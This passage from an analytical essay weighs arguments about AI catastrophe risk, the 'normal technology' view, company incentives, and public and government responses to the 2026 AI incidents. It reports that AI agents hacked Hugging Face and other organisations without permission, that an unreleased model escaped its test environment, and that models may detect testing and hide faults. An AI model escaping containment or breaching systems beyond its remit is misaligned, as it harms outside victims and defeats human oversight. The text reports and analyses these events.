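The paradox matters most for the step in the loss-of-control argument where people fail to stop a system much cleverer than they are. Someone who has never beaten a chess grandmaster can predict losing the next game without predicting the moves, but that prediction is based on past games, and nobody has a record of contests with a superintelligence. Nielsen concedes that the future is partly predictable, since a superintelligence would still have to obey the laws of physics. But nobody can check a step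 that consists only of the claim "it would find a way", and such a step does not meet the standard for a mechanism.

Nielsen's own central worry has such a gap. He asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways to cause a global catastrophe that nobody has yet discovered. If they exist, an AI system might find one, its safeguards might fail, and someone might use the recipe. He considers each of these plausible but cannot give an example of a recipe, and would not publish one if he could. Some people reply that such a thing would already have arisen in nature. He answers that nature depends on chance, whereas a designer can aim for something that chance would almost never produce. This is a fair criticism of their reply, but it does not show that any recipe exists.

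Nielsen has also compared the dispute over AI to the one between Arrhenius and Ångström over carbon dioxide, in which each man trusted a different simple model. He thinks the debate on superintelligence is still at that stage. He sees a further difficulty because a superintelligence, unlike carbon dioxide, can think, and so might do something decisive that nobody could have predicted.

The comparison with climate science helps explain how capable, honest people can disagree. It also shows that a crude model can be right long before most scientists accept it, as Arrhenius's was, and that a reassuring experiment can be misleading, as Ångström's was. But climate scientists already had the laws of radiation and needed better measurements and faster computers to apply them. AI researchers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a system will have, so there is no particular reason to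 expect agreement on a similar timetable.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that much of this discussion starts from a mistaken view of AI. In an April 2025 essay, they argued that AI is a normal technology in the sense that electricity is, which means it can still be important. They object to visions of the future that treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

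Much of their case concerns how long it takes to put a new technology to use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method from the products people build with it, the early adoption of those products, and people's slower adaptation to them. A language model is a method, and a program that helps people write code is a product. He sees a large gap between the two, because a model's test scores do not show whether a product is useful. If he is right, wide deployment will take long enough for people to find and correct many faults along the way.

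Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no meaningful basis in knowledge, according to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). There are no past cases of extinction from AI to count, and nobody has a tested theory for calculating its probability. They therefore want governments to build resilience, which they define as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm", instead of restricting AI in advance.

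They extended the argument in 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay replies to a critic who accepts that AI's economic effects so far look normal, but who thinks its cyber and biological risks justify restrictions on what companies may release. According to Downes, who disagrees with the essay, it objects that such measures restrict people because of harms that are expected but have not been demonstrated, burden people who are not directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government.

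The historical record only partly supports the objection about undemonstrated harm. The United States banned CFCs in spray cans, and scientists paused recombinant DNA research, before anyone had demonstrated harm, and only the danger from CFCs proved serious. Both precautions imposed fairly small burdens. The objection is stronger when a restriction would impose a large burden, as a long halt to AI development would.

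Several replies dispute the claim that change will be slow. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* denies that advanced AI would spread slowly or that AI progress has strict speed limits. It also denies that people could make advanced systems safe through control alone, without giving them acceptable goals. *AI is not normal technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether AI will make the labour market unrecognisable by 2035. But it presents biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic risk, and argues that some of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will.

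Slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, because a person who wants to make a weapon does not have to wait for hospitals and factories to reorganise. The laboratory trial, however, fits Narayanan's point about the gap between a model's test scores and its practical use, because the models did well on biology tests but gave beginners only modest help with laboratory work.

A minister who rejects an estimate of 10 per cent because it has no basis cannot rely on an equally baseless estimate of 0.1 per cent. She can still ask which steps have support, what a precaution would cost, and how high the risk would have to be to justify it. By those criteria, the existing evidence gives her good reason to pay for more tests of concealment and misuse, but it is not enough to show whether a costly restriction is worthwhile.

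Resilience depends on a society surviving its first failures and learning from them. This approach has worked for many technologies, and it may work for AI if early failures are small and people notice them. If models can hide their faults until people rely on them everywhere, small failures may not give enough warning. The 2025 tests could not settle whether models can do this, because some models seem to have detected that they were being tested.

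## Who gains and who is exposed in AI, and what the incidents of 2026 changed

Some early failures became visible in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that companies were testing entered the computer systems of outside organisations without permission. In July, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Pointer (2026) reports in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that agents from major technology firms also breached the websites of research institutions and several government agencies.

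If the visible-event view is right, these incidents should have led people to recognize AI's risks when years of argument could not. The response should instead have depended on who would have to pay for it if the interests view is right.

### Who would pay for caution

The people who decide how fast AI develops would bear much of the loss from slowing it. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the largest such sale in history according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Its new shareholders were paying for growth, which slows when a company holds back a model. Employees who own shares would also lose money, and customers would wait longer for better tools.

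A catastrophe, by contrast, would harm everyone, including developers and investors. They are more like an owner who lives in the flat with the faulty boiler than a landlord who lives in another city, but they also collect most of the profit from taking the risk.

Suppose an AI company would earn an extra $50 billion by releasing a model this year instead of next, but the early release would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $100 trillion. The expected harm from the release is $100 billion, twice what the company gains. But if the company's owners and staff would bear a thousandth of that harm, their share is $100 million, so they would still expect to gain far more than they lose by releasing early.

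A company that cares about the other $99.9 billion may still go ahead. If its four rivals will release anyway, waiting only reduces the added risk from 0.5 to 0.4 points, and its customers may leave while it waits. Governments reason the same way about each other. President Trump has resisted slowing AI because he fears China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

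The public seems to see that AI's benefits and dangers are distributed differently. In an October poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 50 per cent of Americans said AI was good for them personally, but 57 per cent said it was bad for society.

### Two readings of a company's warning

Executives of AI companies warn the public about their own products, something cigarette makers avoided doing for decades. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that they do it for commercial advantage. In 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination and faked images. Talk of extinction, he says, made those harms look small and let the companies present themselves as the only ones able to control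 what they had made.

Kayser-Bril points out that some executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but that none of them stopped. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction in a speech and then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned this together and thinks they more likely saw that the story worked and kept telling it.

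Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a related case after reviewing 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, some of which depended on machines becoming conscious. They think such speculation gets in the way of regulating the harm AI does now. But they searched for papers in September 2024, so their review leaves out the tests of deception that Apollo Research and OpenAI published a year later. Weak academic papers are also poor evidence of why executives issue warnings.

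One of their examples fits the commercial explanation badly. The Center for AI Safety helped draft a California bill that would have required safety tests and made large developers liable for harm, but the governor vetoed it. A company that warned of extinction to escape regulation would not want its warnings to lead to such a bill.

The rival reading is that these warnings go against the speakers' own interests and so deserve extra weight. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says he was working on the risks of AI in 2016, long before he had a company to promote. Some employees have given up more than their employers. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that a researcher left Anthropic in September 2026 because he feared that AI might wipe out humanity. According to NDTV, he left before his shares had vested. His resignation is hard to explain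 as marketing, but it is only one from a large workforce.

Companies would warn about AI whether they were sincere or seeking an advantage, so the useful evidence is what they do when acting on the warning becomes expensive. A company that warns for advantage is likely to prefer voluntary rules, or rules that hurt its rivals more, and to avoid delays that let competitors catch up. A sincere company is likely to accept some delays and let outsiders check its work and publish what they find. Internal documents would be the most helpful evidence. Lawsuits eventually exposed cigarette companies' private doubts about their own reassurances, and if AI warnings are a sales technique, AI companies' documents should show executives less worried than they sound.

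A company may also be sincere and self-interested at once. DuPont's scientists had good reasons to want limits on CFCs, and its managers expected to profit from the limits.

### How the companies behaved in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The interests view predicts this, because the company withdrew the promise for the case where keeping it would hurt the company most.

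By the end of the summer, both leading companies had paused some of their AI training. OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Anthropic then temporarily halted some reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns. It also postponed selling its shares to the public.

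These decisions were probably expensive, but they are weak evidence that the companies believe AI could cause a catastrophe. A company that dismissed the risk of extinction would still pause to fix a system that had broken into someone else's computers, if only because the next victim might sue.

Other companies saw less need to wait. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four advanced models between mid-October and 18 November. A Google manager had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their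 successors.

Anthropic's conduct in November is harder to dismiss. On the 30th, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also temporarily stopped releasing new frontier models to the public and moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security.

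Smaller experiments continue during the delay, and the announcement came 11 days after the share sale, too late to deter buyers. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, but Anthropic has imposed only 14 days on itself. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and rivals. A company that sincerely wanted a 90-day wait for everyone might still choose 14 days if its rivals were not waiting.

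Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, suspects a different motive. Freedom Bunker reports his argument that only companies with large legal teams could comply with such rules, so the existing leaders would write them and shut everyone else out. Rules for the most advanced models would not affect a small video company, but they might discourage investors from backing a new rival to Anthropic. Amodei has also asked for limited exemptions from competition law so that companies can coordinate on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Governments normally forbid rivals to agree to hold back products because customers end up paying more, so it matters a great deal whether regulators or the companies set the limits.

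Some critics accept that Amodei is sincere but think he is making matters worse. He hopes that if Anthropic leads the industry while behaving responsibly, others will copy it. But a company has to race to lead, and thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this encourages others to race towards superintelligence too. Thezvi agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says it does not always do so.

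In April Kayser-Bril could fairly write that executives warned of disaster and carried on as before. By December that was no longer true of OpenAI or Anthropic, though their pauses lasted only weeks, which is short for companies whose leaders say that humanity's future may be at stake. In October Anthropic also agreed to let METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices. The following month METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI as they would without it, which gives the public independent evidence for that part of the company's warning.

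### How companies and governments responded

Employees of AI companies published an open letter in July, and on 12 September Dario Amodei himself called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought people would find the attacks easy to dismiss, since nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with the same faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

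Amodei had already believed for years that AI was dangerous, but the incident helped persuade him to support a slowdown. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. Leaders of other large AI companies soon joined his call (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

Some of the government action that autumn had begun before the incidents. New York had finished the RAISE Act, its law on advanced AI models, by April, according to Mondaq. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI companies became public in September, but Axios reported that it had started before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached Hugging Face. Senator Josh Hawley responded directly to the breach by opening an inquiry into it.

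On 29 September leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that calls for internal and external reviews. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and von der Leyen told the European Parliament that she would hold talks with the leading laboratories.

Trump dismissed calls for further regulation and has described warnings about AI as a "hoax". Members of Congress from both parties had proposed laws, and the incidents may have opened what Kingdon called a policy window. But Pointer reported in October that none of the proposals was likely to advance soon, because Congress had gone into recess before the midterm elections. At the end of November, Amodei was still setting out principles for a law.

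Voters did not clearly push the president to change course. In a CBS poll from mid-September, Americans wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, yet most also wanted to develop it faster than China does, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Asked to choose in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 per cent put safe development ahead of staying in front of other countries, and 23 per cent put staying in front first. Trump's voters were more divided. In a Public First poll for Politico, 44 per cent favoured a pause and 40 per cent wanted to continue, and nearly half thought the United States should not fall behind even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

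Neither party had much to gain from the issue. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 67 per cent of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but only 23 per cent trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21 per cent trusted Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither.

The companies had to repair their own systems and answer to those they had harmed, and they changed their practices within weeks. The president could leave the problem to them. As at Minamata, the event had the most effect on those who could not avoid responsibility for it, and in 2026 that included the companies at fault.

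### Whether the public was already worried

Polls from September and October show widespread worry about AI, but most cannot show that the incidents caused it. Few surveys have asked Americans the same question about AI over many years, according to Our World in Data. The table lists results from before and after the July incident by date. Only rows with the same question are comparable.

| Date | What Americans told pollsters | Share |
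|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| November 2023 | The same | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | The same | 36% |
| June 2026 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 52% |
| August 2026 | AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% |
| September 2026 | The same | 39% |
| September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
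| October 2026 | AI's growth brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% |

YouGov polled 20,810 people for the first figure, shortly after the call for a moratorium. YouGov (2023) found slightly less concern in November, and MarketingProfs reports that it had fallen again by the end of 2024. YouGov (2025) then found more people worried about extinction than in March of that year, so concern was rising again well before any agent broke into Hugging Face.

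Wider unease about AI was also growing before the incidents. The June figure, from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), was up from 37 per cent in 2021. Most of the increase among people aged 30 and over came in the first two years. Among younger adults the share kept rising, from 47 per cent in 2025 to 55 per cent in June 2026, according to Tynes, in *Pew*. Many of them were worried about jobs, a concern unrelated to agents escaping from tests.

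In polls by Reuters and Ipsos, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact rose from 36 per cent in August 2026 to 39 per cent in September, the highest since they began asking in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about as large, the 95 per cent margin of error on the change is nearly 4 points, so the rise could be due to chance. Both polls also came after OpenAI's disclosure, so even a real rise might have been due more to Amodei's essay and the researcher's resignation than to the break-in, especially as 69 per cent of respondents had followed the news that AI companies wanted to slow down.

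British polls suggest that warnings alone can raise public concern about AI. In 2023, after six years of tracking, the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival jumped by 10 points, although no accident had occurred. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) linked the jump to experts' statements in the news. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* (September 2026) also followed a week of warnings, but this time those who gave the warnings could cite the incidents, so the 2026 poll cannot separate the effect of the warnings from that of the incidents.

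Americans also reacted to the same news differently according to their politics. Between 2023 and September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals and went from 45 to 44 per cent among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Conservative concern may have fallen and then recovered in between. Still, a visible event is supposed to persuade people who had rejected the argument, and conservatives were no more worried at the end than at the start. Kahan would expect this once the president had called the warnings a hoax.

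YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes opinion as moving fast by late September. The most likely explanation seems to be that the incidents sped up a change that was already under way. The wording of the questions leaves some doubt about what changed, because someone who is "concerned about the possibility" of extinction may think it likely, or very unlikely but dreadful.

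### Whether an incident without victims is warning enough

Many people who worry about AI have long assumed that governments would do nothing until an AI system caused a disaster, or "warning shot". Some even hoped for a small one. Others think politicians could act without a disaster, because an AI catastrophe would kill them and their families too, whereas an oil spill would not. Governments did take the atomic bomb seriously before anyone had exploded one.

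The Hugging Face incident fell between these two expectations. It was a real failure that harmed a victim outside the laboratory, but nobody died. Agents had pursued aims that nobody gave them and had gone beyond the limits of a test, which supported some steps in the argument about loss of control. But people found out and stopped them, so the incident did not support the last step.

Two reasonable people could therefore draw opposite conclusions. Suppose both had thought there was a 20 per cent chance that AI systems would seriously defy their instructions in the real world, and a 20 per cent chance that people would then fail to stop them, which makes a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe. After the incident, both raise the chance of defiance to 90 per cent. The first is a little reassured that people coped and lowers the chance of failing to stop the systems to 10 per cent, so her estimate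 of a catastrophe rises to 9 per cent. The second is greatly reassured and lowers it to 4 per cent, so his estimate falls to 3.6 per cent. Amodei reasons more like the first, and stresses that the next agents will be more capable. Those who see AI as a normal technology could reason like the second and take the incident as a sign that resilience works.

The October poll suggests that much of the public accepts the narrower lesson. Seventy-three per cent of Americans, including majorities of both parties, saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems. Only 33 per cent saw a high risk of extinction (40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans). Nobody seems to have asked the same questions in June, so some of those people may have feared hacking all along. People who want to know whether something far worse could follow an event still have to judge an argument, because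 the event can only show what happened in it.

When OpenAI paused training in August 2026, a visible incident had occurred but had not caused mass harm. Experts still disagreed widely about the chance of a catastrophe, and they could check some steps of the mechanism that might lead to one, but not the last step. Slowing down was against the companies' commercial interests, although they had their own reasons to prevent another break-in.
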